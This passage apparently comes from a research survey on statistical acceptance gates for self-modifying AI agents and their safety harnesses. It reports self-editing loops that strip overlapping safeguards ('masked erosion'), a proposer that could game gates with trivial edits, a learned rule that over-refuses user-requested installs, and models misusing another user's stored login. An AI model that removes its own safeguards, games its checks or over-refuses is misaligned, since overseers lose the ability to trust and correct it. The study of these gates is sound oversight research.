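Self-Harness would also accept the version that edits the audit log, unless the edit made tasks fail. Because it scores only task success, its gains in all nine experiments are no evidence of safety. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) tests capability slightly more thoroughly, requiring a minimum gain on the current batch of tasks and allowing only a limited loss on each recent batch. Before these tests, a separate judge model checks whether the edit has copied failed questions and their answers into the harness.

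Such gates compare observed scores, which is risky even for capability. In the experiments by Gao, Qi and Cui, when a gate accepted any update with a higher score, on average 45.59% of the accepted updates were actually inferior, compared with 2.78% under the statistical gate.

#### SHE

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent's safety harness. GPT-5.5 analyzes the agent's failures and edits one or more of four parts of the harness: the system prompt, a bank of rules, a memory of unresolved failures, and the policy on tool use. A validity check removes edits that block things without good reason or only appear to improve safety. Each remaining candidate runs on 15 tasks, twice in an ordinary version and twice under each of five kinds of attack.

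In 20 rounds, the gate accepted five candidates, four of them by round 5 and the last at round 17. Some of the rejected ones had improved one score at the expense of another. On 185 other tasks from the same benchmark, the final harness did better than the starting one on each measure:

| Measure | Starting harness | Final harness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe behaviour without an attack | 25.7% | 19.8% |
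| Tasks completed under attack | 33.5% | 47.6% |

GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged these results, so the edits may partly fit its biases as a judge. The AgentHarm results are more convincing because SHE never trained on that benchmark and a different model, GPT-4o, judged the runs. The harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%.

Each round included 150 runs under attack, so a single run could change the attack success rate by 0.7 percentage points. The gate could not distinguish a change that small from chance. The overall improvement is large enough to be believable, but some of the five accepted edits may not have contributed to it.

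#### Enmo Safety

The experiments in *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) show more clearly how small tests affect a gate. The harness screens requests for signs of harm, adds safety instructions and marks outside documents as untrusted. A model proposes one edit at a time.

The first series produced 11 distinct proposals. Fixed checks blocked five before any testing, four of them because they contained wording that could weaken safety. The gate rejected four more, including two that would have raised the measured unsafe rate, and accepted the remaining two.

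Single test items decided several of these verdicts. The gate used 90 attack prompts, and one edit passed because the number of unsafe answers fell from one to zero. An earlier edit had failed because a technical error lost one of its results, so one unsafe answer in 89 looked worse than one in 90. Khan and colleagues then changed the gate to compare only items that both versions had completed. The gate allowed refusals to rise by 2 points, but this tolerance made no difference because, with about 30 harmless prompts, a single extra refusal adds 3.3 points.

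The gate also pooled all kinds of attack into one unsafe rate. On new test items, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had an unsafe rate of 1.8% both without a harness and with the evolved one. But two changes had cancelled out:

| Unsafe outcome for Claude Haiku 4.5 | No harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions planted in a document | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Complied with a harmful request | 0.0% | 2.7% |
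| All attacks together | 1.8% | 1.8% |

These differences could be due to chance, but they show why the combined rule tests every safety dimension separately. The accepted edits told the model not to refuse certain kinds of requests, and the model apparently treated them as permission to write political misinformation. The gate had not tested the edits on GPT-5.3-Codex, where compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. Khan and colleagues later required candidates to pass on both models.

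The revised gate rejected one candidate because unsafe answers from Haiku rose from two to three. On 290 previously unused items, that candidate was at least as safe on both models as the version in use, and it refused fewer harmless requests on Haiku. Khan and colleagues still didn't adopt it, because one run was weak evidence and they wanted another unseen test. They were right, because choosing a candidate for its results on the final test would have turned that test into another development set.

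They point out that a gate based on statistical significance would need far more test items than their budget allowed. This is a fair objection to the combined rule too, because after 90 runs without harm the upper bound on the harm rate is still 3.3%, so no candidate could have met a 2% ceiling. A small developer can instead limit what the agent can do, so that a higher harm rate is tolerable, but shouldn't present a small test as proof of safety.

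### Changes made to improve safety

A rule that always required more capability would reject almost every safety repair. When a change is meant to improve safety, the rule therefore requires a gain on the declared safety goal and only requires capability to stay within a margin. The other safety dimensions must still be non-inferior, and the thresholds and invariants stay the same.

Suppose a new permission check reduces harmful deletions from 45 to 24 in 3,000 paired tests. Only the incumbent causes harm in 27 of the tests, and only the candidate does in 6. The harm rate falls by 0.7 percentage points, with a lower bound of about 0.4. On 1,000 paired tasks, the incumbent alone solves 40 and the candidate alone solves 30. The success rate therefore falls by 1 percentage point, with an upper bound of about 2.4, so the change passes if the capability margin is 3 points.

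The capability margin can reasonably be wider than the safety margins, because later changes can recover lost capability but can't undo some harms. It still needs a limit, or the gate would accept a system that refuses everything. SHE allows no measured loss of utility, yet one of its learned rules stops the agent from installing an app even when the user asks it to. This scores as safer behaviour on the benchmark, but the user might well call it over-refusal. The margin should therefore cover over-refusal tests too.

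A gate without such a margin can lead developers to bypass it. Khan and colleagues found that an instruction in their harness, stating that the screening had found no sign of harm, made the model more permissive toward disguised requests that the screening missed. With letters swapped for similar-looking digits and symbols in the requests, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of harmful tool tasks with the harness and none without it. Rewording the instruction brought this back to zero but made all four tested models refuse more harmless tool tasks. Khan and colleagues adopted the new wording after a human review, without running the gate, which would probably have rejected it. The change may well have been worth the extra refusals, but the developers should have decided in advance how many they would accept.

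Developers also have to record the purpose of a change before testing it. If a candidate fails to improve capability, its developers might then look for a gain on any of eight safety dimensions. If the change had no effect on any of them and the tests are independent, they will find at least one false gain at the 5% level about 34% of the time.

Keeping the incumbent is a safe default only if the incumbent meets the thresholds. Suppose a new kind of attack raises its harm rate to 5%, and a repair brings the rate down to 3%. With a ceiling of 2%, the rule rejects the repair and leaves the more dangerous version running. The gate should therefore apply step 2 to the incumbent as well, which requires no extra runs because both versions go through the same tests. If the incumbent fails, operators should restore an earlier version that still passes, restrict the system or switch it off. If people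 depend on the system, operators may have to use the repaired version for a while, but only with tighter restrictions and without recording it as having passed.

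## Accepting many changes in a row

The combined rule decides on one candidate, but a self-modifying system may send hundreds through the same gate. Two separate problems then build up.

One problem is *accumulated loss*, where the small losses permitted for each change add up. If each change may be up to 1 point less safe than the latest version, 20 accepted changes can lower safety by 20 points, even if every decision is correct.

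The other is *accumulated error*. Now and then the gate accepts a candidate that breaks the rule. If 50 unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

The gate has to compare candidates with a different reference version to prevent accumulated loss. Larger tests don't prevent it, because even a perfect test would accept all 20 of those changes. The gate needs stricter or fewer tests to limit accumulated error.

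### Bio-creep

Accumulated loss is a known problem in drug research. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the original. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*. Feng and colleagues, whose acceptability condition for medical software came up in the last section, argue that software is at greater risk because companies can change it quickly and easily.

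They simulated a diagnostic program with margins of 5 points on sensitivity and specificity, under three patterns of proposals:

- **Steady decline.** Each proposal loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns. Every two changes therefore lower both by 1.25 points.
- **Ups and downs.** Proposals improve for 15 rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better.
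- **Large gains.** Each proposal improves both measures by 4 points.

The table shows average sensitivity over 50 simulated runs. The first two result columns give the final version's score, and the last gives the average over the whole run.

| Candidate must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Ups and downs | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
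| The latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Every approved version (BAC policy) | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Every approved version (BABR policy) | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the steady decline scenario, comparing each candidate with the latest version let the program lose 7.3 points in about nine updates, more than the margin allows for any single change. Comparing with the original prevented this but did badly in the scenario with ups and downs, because the original was poor there and the policy let the program lose much of what it had gained. The policies that compare each candidate with every approved version avoided both problems. In the scenario with large gains, however, they averaged 1.4 to 1.8 points less than comparison with the latest version because they approved good updates more slowly.

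For a safety score S, a margin ε and accepted versions v₀, v₁, …, the stricter requirement is

S(candidate) ≥ max S(vⱼ) − ε.

If the gate's decisions are correct, the system can never fall more than ε below its safest accepted version, however many changes it makes.

The two policies at the bottom of the table limit different error rates. Both define a *bad approval* as an update that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so bio-creep counts as an error. The BAC (bad approval count) policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent rounds. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in 15 rounds. The policy tests a candidate against older versions first and stops at the first failure, so the extra comparisons need no correction for multiple testing. Each candidate's tests use up part of the limit, and that part becomes available again when the tests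 drop out of the window.

BABR stands for bad approval and benchmark ratios. A *benchmark* is an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark. The policy limits bad approvals and bad benchmarks relative to the number of benchmarks, so a company that keeps making real progress can have more updates tested at a lenient level. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals because a company could inflate it by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

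Of its earlier versions, a self-modifying system probably needs to run only the original and the one with the best proven safety record on each new set of safety cases, because running every accepted version soon takes a lot of computing. When a later version proves safer than the one with the best record, it becomes the new reference.

Developers could instead divide the total margin among the changes. But if they spread 1 point over 20 changes, each would get a margin of 0.05 points, and testing a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent would take about 400 times as many cases as with the full margin. Using a fixed reference avoids this at first. But once the incumbent has used 0.8 of the permitted 1 point, an equally safe candidate has only 0.2 points of slack and needs 25 times as many cases as at the start. In practice, the system then has to regain some safety before it can change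 much else, which seems a reasonable requirement.

Both BAC and BABR assume that a version that is better now will stay better. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, the BAC policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. AI agents face the same problem when attackers change their methods. The gate should therefore rerun the reference versions on current cases rather than rely on their old scores.

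The FDA's 2019 proposal, which prompted this work, has since become the *predetermined change control plan*. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the planned modifications, provide a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their impact. The assessment should compare the modified device with the unmodified one and cover the cumulative effect of all the changes, so it guards against bio-creep. But the maker has to describe specific modifications in advance, which isn't possible for a system with an open-ended proposer.

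### A budget for false acceptances

An error budget limits the chance of any false acceptance over a whole series of tests. Let δ be the total allowance and αₖ the error rate of the kth test. The chance of at least one false acceptance is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within δ if

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

This holds even if the candidates depend on one another, which they do, because each accepted change shapes later proposals. If developers know that there will be 50 tests, a total of 5% gives each test 0.1%. If they don't know the number, they can use a rule that Wu and colleagues propose for Statistical Gödel Machines (SGM):

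αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The kth test gets δ/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when these shares are added, and the total never exceeds δ. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the fiftieth 0.002%.

The gate also has to freeze each candidate before it draws the test cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change improves the score, so the incumbent's score never falls. SGM requires a strict improvement over the incumbent, so it also prevents accumulated loss, but only on the score it tests.

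Wu and colleagues' main experiment improves a routine that approximates the area under a curve. The routine can change only the number of intervals it uses, and its score is the share of 36 problems it solves within a given tolerance. At each of two tolerances, they ran each gate 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run. The "screening only" gate accepts any gain on eight sampled problems. The next two gates add a larger confirmation test after screening. One runs each test at the 5% level, and the other keeps the total across all tests within 5%.

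| Tolerance | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance (95% interval) | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Screening only | 76.50% (74.59–78.31) | 75.82% | 320.0 |
| 10⁻³ | 5% per test | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 77.68% | 2,634.3 |
| 10⁻³ | SGM | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 77.66% | 2,848.0 |
| 10⁻³ | Reject everything | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 47.22% | 0.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Screening only | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 320.0 |
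| 10⁻⁴ | 5% per test | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 858.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | SGM | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 1,020.7 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Reject everything | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 33.33% | 0.0 |

At the looser tolerance, confirmation eliminated the errors that screening made in three quarters of the runs. But the ordinary 5% test did this as well as SGM, with slightly fewer tests. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no errors, so the extra testing achieved nothing. The table is good evidence for confirming a gain on more cases but provides none for the budget itself.

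The budget did reduce errors in a separate set of artificial simulations. False acceptances occurred in 0.15–0.20% of SGM runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% of runs that tested each change at the 5% significance level. Almost all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, and either method accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. When the possible gains were small, the budget also made SGM accept fewer real improvements, about 0.3 per run compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test.

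Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on a real image classifier, with 25,000 random draws per test. The gate accepted the first candidate, which was right where the incumbent was wrong in 3,941 draws and wrong where the incumbent was right in 954. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on development data, but in the confirmation draws only the candidate was right in 401 and only the incumbent was right in 405, so the gate rejected it.

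SEA, an agent architecture released in July 2026, builds on this work. According to Wu and colleagues, it combines a fixed error budget with tests that can stop early, and one of its controllers reuses SGM's way of spending the budget. Each statistical tool has known guarantees on its own, but Wu and colleagues leave open whether the tools remain safe when combined in a system whose own changes alter the data it later sees.

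### Evidence as a bet

A gate can use fewer test cases by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Stopping this way inflates the error rate of an ordinary test, as explained in the section on thresholds. An *e-value* avoids the problem by treating the test as a bet against the hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the incumbent.

*PACE* uses a simple version. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and runs both versions on the same tasks. It ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. Whenever only the candidate succeeds, the stake grows by half, and whenever only the incumbent succeeds, the stake halves. After two wins, a loss and another win, it is

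1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.69.

If the candidate is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the gate checks it. A gate with a 5% error rate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. That takes eight straight wins, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, or ten wins if there is one loss.

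*PACE* applies this 5% limit to each decision separately, so it still permits an average of up to 2.5 false acceptances over 50 bad candidates. In its experiments, language models with up to 3 billion parameters revised their own prompts. When no large improvement was available, a greedy gate, which keeps any candidate with a higher observed score, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check found no benefit in 72–100% of them. The betting gate accepted fewer than one change per run. When the researcher planted one harmful instruction, the betting gate accepted its removal and no other change. Each result comes from only three to five runs, and *PACE* doesn't test other kinds of self-modification.

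A gate can also look at which tasks an edit breaks. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, count the tasks that only the candidate solves (w) and those that only the incumbent solves (ℓ). Their gate accepts an edit if three conditions hold:

- w − λℓ > 0, where λ is at least 1, so a broken task counts at least as much as a repaired one.
- Wins make up a significantly larger share of the differences than λ/(1 + λ), the break-even point.
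- The edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks the incumbent solved.

With λ at 1, eight wins and no losses pass at the 5% level, while five wins and three losses do not. On OfficeQA, a benchmark of office documents, edits accepted by a greedy gate broke 42.8% of the tasks DeepSeek-V4 had already solved. Edits accepted by SAGE broke none, and the final score rose from 32.93 to 45.12. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. But Wang and colleagues reuse the same validation tasks throughout, and acknowledge that their guarantee covers only a single comparison, not the whole run.

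### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

Gao and colleagues aim for something between a limit per decision and a limit on any error at all. Their gate, TRUST, controls the *false evolution rate*, which is the expected share of accepted updates that lose at least the margin. If q is the permitted share, Bₜ what remains of it before round t, Rₜ₋₁ the number of updates accepted so far and ρₜ the fraction of the remainder to spend, the error rate for the round is

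αₜ = ρₜ × Bₜ × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. In their experiments q is 30% and there are 30 rounds. With equal spending, the first test gets an error rate of 1%, and after four acceptances the next gets 5%. A language model can shift spending towards candidates it considers promising, and the guarantee doesn't depend on its being right.

The last section compared TRUST with a greedy gate by the share of accepted updates that were inferior, which here means every update that failed to improve the score on held-out tasks. Adding the other gates shows what each kind of limit costs:

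| Gate | What it limits | Accepted updates that did not improve | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| PACE | Error in each decision | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | Any error in the run | 0% | 2.8 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | Any error in the run | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | Share of bad acceptances | 2.78% | 24.8 |

The SGM gates avoided errors mainly by accepting almost no updates. One accepted none, and the other accepted three across all its runs, because the validation sets held only 200 examples, too few for the strict tests.

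The guarantee for TRUST is much weaker than its results. It covers only losses of 10 points or more, and it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose that much. It also measures each loss against the latest incumbent, so three updates in a row that each lose 9 points would lower the score by 27 points without any of them counting as an error. Gao and colleagues saw no such decline, but the gate doesn't rule out bio-creep.

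The formula could also be open to the trick that Feng and colleagues foresaw. Every accepted update raises the error rates allowed in later tests, even if the update changes nothing important. A proposer could therefore make many trivial edits to get a more lenient test for a risky one. Counting only proven improvements would remove most of this incentive.

### Reused tests and the winner's curse

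These guarantees mostly assume fresh test cases, but many systems reuse one small set. A candidate's score depends on both quality and luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck, an effect called the *winner's curse*. Suppose four candidates are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 5 points. The highest scorer of the four will look about 5 points better than it is, and the highest scorer of 16 will look about 9 points better.

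Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and a greedy gate scored them on the same selection set every time. They used 600 other items to estimate true accuracy. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the true accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. Two published prompt optimisers also overstated their gains with 16 validation items, GEPA by as much as 26 points and MIPROv2 by as much as 7.

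After the first rewrite of a very short starting instruction, only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, so rewrites were often accepted mainly because of a lucky score.

Reusing test items can also hold a system back. An incumbent that won by luck keeps its inflated score on the same items, and a better candidate has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

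Using fresh items corrects the reported gain more reliably than it increases the actual gain. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Drawing new selection items every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting they tried. The stricter acceptance rules they tested did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs, and their pre-registered runs did not reproduce the decline that *PACE* had observed under greedy acceptance.

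This conflicts with TRUST less than it seems to, because TRUST's average gain was only about a point higher than the greedy gate's, and the greedy gate did better in two of the six settings. Strict gates probably do more to prevent unjustified changes than to raise the final task score. That is still important for safety, because developers need to know how dangerous the system is even if the gate doesn't make it more capable.

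Fresh cases are expensive, but there are two partial substitutes. One is TRUST, which requires more evidence from a task it may have used before, in proportion to the chance that it has. In one setting, 23.33% of the updates it accepted without this correction were not improvements, and that share fell to zero with the strongest correction. But someone has to guess how large an advantage reuse gives, because Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating it from data.

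Wu and colleagues instead freeze the candidate and then draw new random samples from one large pool. The test remains valid for performance on that pool, even if some items repeat. It doesn't show that the candidate will do as well on items outside the pool, and a proposer that learns the pool's peculiarities can widen the difference in performance. This difference could be serious for safety tests, because a real attacker can use attacks that aren't in the pool.

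### From task scores to safety

The experiments with SGM, PACE, TRUST and SAGE all certify task performance. SAGE's "regressions" are tasks the agent used to solve, so they don't measure harm. An accepted candidate could leak files without this counting as an error in the error budget. Certifying safety with the same statistical tools requires a different hypothesis and different test cases.

As in the combined rule, the hypothesis to refute is that the candidate breaks the ceiling or the margin, but here the margin is measured against a fixed reference version instead of the incumbent. The test cases must give the system an opportunity to cause the harm.

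The bet changes too. PACE ignores tasks on which both versions get the same result. That would waste most of the evidence about a rare harm, because a long series of cases without harm is exactly what a safe candidate should produce. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the gate could multiply its stake as follows:

| Result on a case | Stake multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both versions cause harm, or neither does | 1.005 |
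| Only the reference causes harm | 1.505 |
| Only the candidate causes harm | 0.505 |

Each case multiplies the stake by 1 + ½(x + 0.01), where x is −1 if only the candidate causes harm, 1 if only the reference does, and 0 if they do not differ. If the candidate's harm rate is at least 1 percentage point higher than the reference's, the stake does not grow on average, so the limit of 20 still corresponds to a 5% error rate. A candidate that never differs from the reference passes after 601 cases. Each case in which only the candidate causes harm adds about 137 cases without a difference to the number it needs to pass.

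At each attempt, the gate can test every safety dimension at the full αₖ, because a candidate has to pass all the tests. The test for a capability gain can have its own, larger error budget, because accepting a safe but useless change does little damage.

Limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad is reasonable when operators can reverse the harm. When the harm would be severe or permanent, such as an agent destroying its users' data, developers should limit the chance of accepting even one bad change, because any number of good updates wouldn't make up for it.

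### The price of a long series

An error budget makes each new test stricter. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect on a candidate that wins 55% of the time and loses 45%. Their gate may use at most 512 results. The fourth column shows the most power that any valid test could have with 512 results, and the last column shows the number of results needed for 80% power under Hoeffding's inequality.

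| Attempt | Error rate | Power of their test | Highest possible power | Results for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without a budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% | 1,800 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% | 2,030 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% | 3,270 |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 4,040 |

With a fixed number of cases, progress almost stops by the 40th attempt, and a better test couldn't prevent this. But the number of cases needed only doubles between the first attempt and the 40th, so a developer who can generate more cases can make a long series of attempts. The same is true of the safety bet above, where a candidate that never differs from the reference needs about 740 cases at the first attempt and 1,540 at the tenth.

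Shrinking improvements are a bigger obstacle. A gain half as large takes four times as many cases to confirm at any error rate, and later gains are often smaller because the system has already made the easy ones. (The section on proof explains when a finite budget eventually stops acceptances altogether.)

Developers can make a budget of final-test attempts last longer by submitting fewer candidates. The proposer can use development cases to choose among edits, and can also combine ten edits into one candidate, which uses one attempt instead of ten. The gate then tests the edits together, as they will run, but a harmful edit can pass if the other nine reduce harm enough to offset it. If the combination fails, the result doesn't show which edit was responsible.

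Starting a new budget restores the power but gives up the original guarantee. Ten successive budgets of 5% allow a total risk of up to 50%. Feng and colleagues' moving window has a similar effect, because it limits errors only over recent rounds. They conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can offer both fast approval and indefinite error control. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years and that the automatic policy handle the updates in between. An AI agent that changes every day would need such reviews far more often. Each review should compare the current version with the original on new cases, and the people who approve a new budget should record the extra risk they are accepting.

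## Safety losses that tests of the new version miss

A candidate can pass every test, and not by luck, yet still leave the system less safe. Suppose a coding agent has two safeguards against deleting the wrong files: it has to ask the owner first, and it has to do a dry run. If either one is enough to prevent the harm, removing the other leaves the harm rate at zero, so the tests show no problem. But if the remaining safeguard fails, there is no longer a second one to prevent the damage.

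So and colleagues call such a removal *masked*, because the remaining safeguards hide its effect. They call the gradual loss of overlapping safeguards *masked erosion*.

### Depth of protection

So and colleagues set traps in two environments. In AppWorld, the agent's notes contain another user's working login for the app it has to use. In OpsSim, a simulated operations service, the agent clears out stale entries, and its notes suggest a command that would also delete an entry still in use. The agent's written instructions contain four safeguards in each environment:

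| AppWorld | OpsSim |
|---|---|
| Owner labels: every note names the user it belongs to | Touch only the entries the ticket covers |
| Login matching: use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own | Ask the owner before deleting |
| Account check: after logging in, check whose account it is | Use admin rights only after a permission error |
| Own-login rule: never use anyone else's login | Do a dry run before any wildcard deletion |

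Four safeguards allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, from all of them to none, and So and colleagues measured the harm rate of each. They count a combination as protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. Its *depth* is

depth = the smallest number of safeguards whose removal takes the harm rate above 5%.

At a depth of 2, any one safeguard can fail without exposing the system. At 1, a single failure can be enough, and at 0 the system is already unprotected. (So and colleagues call this number the "margin", but *depth* avoids confusion with the non-inferiority margin.) These are some of the AppWorld results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the study's main model:

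| Safeguards in place | Harm rate | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| Owner labels only | 0% | 1 |
| Login matching only | 0.8% | 1 |
| Account check and own-login rule | 5.8% | 0 |
| Own-login rule only | 16.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

The 5.8% is barely above the limit, and all of it comes from the audit, which counted the account check itself as use of someone else's login. If the check isn't counted, the starting depth is 3, but the study's conclusions stay the same.

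The candidate caused harm that the incumbent avoided in only 1.6% of harm tests when a removal left the system protected, compared with 42.2% when it left the system unprotected. A gate with four harm tests per decision would detect a rate of 1.6% about 6% of the time. Larger harm tests don't solve the problem, because the candidate does stay below the ceiling and its safety loss shows up only when another safeguard fails.

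### What the gates let through

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, each round proposed removing one safeguard chosen at random. These loops show how gates respond to such proposals, not how often real systems make them. A typical loop had eight rounds, with 40 test tasks per round, about four of which contained a trap. These are the AppWorld results for five of the gates, with six loops each:

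| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Average final depth |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: the candidate solves more tasks | 5 | 0.33 |
| Greedy, with a veto if any trap in the batch shows new harm | 1 | 0.83 |
| Greedy, with 120 extra harm runs | 0 | 1.17 |
| Greedy, with a harm test for each safeguard removed in turn | 0 | 1.33 |
| Paired significance test on task success | 0 | 1.83 |

The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed removals, mostly by luck. Its final versions solved 35.8% of new tasks, compared with 40.0% for the starting harness, so the apparent gains weren't real. The paired test accepted only 4% of the removals, but it protects safeguards by being hard to pass, even for useful edits. An edit with a real gain of 7.5 points passed it 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. The remaining risk also accumulates over rounds, and So and colleagues project that 19% of loops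 under the paired test would be unprotected after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

With the 120 extra harm runs, every loop stayed protected, but five of the six ended with a depth of only 1. In a version of OpsSim with only one safeguard against each trap, the same audit rejected all 23 removals that had passed the greedy test. Harm tests can therefore catch the removal of the last safeguard but miss the earlier removal of the others.

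A significance test helps much less when a safeguard lowers task success, because removing it then produces a real gain. With three steps per ticket in OpsSim, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The paired test left 7 of 12 loops unprotected in this setting, and the greedy gate left 11.

Larger test batches made this worse. So and colleagues gave the agent a fourth step, which made the safeguards free, and then had the owner ignore some of its questions. This let them choose how much success the rule about asking would cost. The table shows how many of six loops the paired test left unprotected:

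| Success lost by asking the owner | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8 points | Not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | Not run |

A larger batch lets the gate detect a smaller gain, and so accept the removal of a safeguard that lowers the score by less. To pass at the 5% level, a candidate must solve at least five tasks that the incumbent fails, even if it fails none that the incumbent solves, since 0.5⁵ is 3.1% and 0.5⁴ is 6.3%. Five tasks are 25 points in a batch of 20, 12.5 points in a batch of 40 and about 4 points in a batch of 120. The 120-task batches drew repeatedly from a pool of 60 ordinary tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed 4 of their 10 acceptances. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the exact score reductions at which protection fails.

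### When the model changes after approval

Losing layers of protection matters when something else changes, such as the model. In one AppWorld loop, the gate rejected any change that showed new harm in its batch, yet it accepted the removal of the account check, the owner labels and the own-login rule, one after another, leaving only login matching. With the final harness, DeepSeek misused another user's login in 2.5% of runs, and Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, did so in 57.5%. Neither model did so with the starting harness.

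Owner labels and login matching were interchangeable for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the labels. Across the final versions So and colleagues tested, Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 200 runs with the labels and at least one other safeguard, 9 of 40 with the labels alone, and 89 of 200 without the labels. Overlapping safeguards protect best when they fail independently, but written safeguards all depend on the same model to follow them, so changing the model can disable several at once.

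Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so an operator would have little reason to use it for them. With two stronger models, the eroded harnesses that had still been protected under DeepSeek showed only about 2.5 points more misuse than the harnesses the paired test had kept. The 57.5% figure is an extreme case, and a more likely model change would probably do less damage.

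A model's own habits can also hide the loss of a rule. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues deleted the instruction to get the customer's confirmation before making changes, but DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. No test with that model would reveal the missing instruction, but a model without the habit might need it.

Safety can also erode while the listed safeguards stay unchanged. The prompt optimiser GEPA kept every credential rule word for word in its three final harnesses, but in two of them it rewrote the notes into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek still followed the rules, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. Although this is weak evidence from very few runs, the depth measure would have missed the change because it counts only listed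 safeguards.

An approval should therefore list the model, tools and permissions used in the tests, and stop applying when any of them changes. Replacing the model creates a new candidate even if the harness stays the same.

### Two ways to keep depth

So and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one freezes the safety text and lets the loop edit everything else. In four AppWorld loops where a model wrote its own edits, the final versions solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, the highest figure for any gate in those loops. They caused no harm with DeepSeek and misused logins in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected and lowered task success by about 5 points compared with the greedy gate.

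Developers have to know which text to freeze, and text added elsewhere can undermine the frozen text. One final harness contained a new tip against "extra profile/account checks", which discouraged a check that the frozen text required.

The other remedy is to test the candidate with each safeguard removed in turn, and to accept it only if every reduced version still meets the harm limit. This kept every loop protected in both environments. But in three-step OpsSim it preserved three safeguards that hinder the task, and task success fell by 35 points. The remedy also tests only whether a safeguard matters, so it can miss changes to the safeguard's wording. In all three loops with freely written edits, it let the model weaken the login-matching rule.

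The extra testing takes many runs. The test by So and colleagues used 30 harm runs per removed safeguard, and a reduced version with a true harm rate of 10%, twice the limit, would pass it 18% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 runs without harm, or 236 for four safeguards. With a 1% limit, four safeguards would need about 1,200 runs.

Freezing is probably the better default for safeguards that developers can identify, and removal tests can then show whether those safeguards overlap. It is better still to enforce a safeguard with software outside the model where possible, as with hard invariants. In tests by So and colleagues, two models followed none of the written safeguards reliably.

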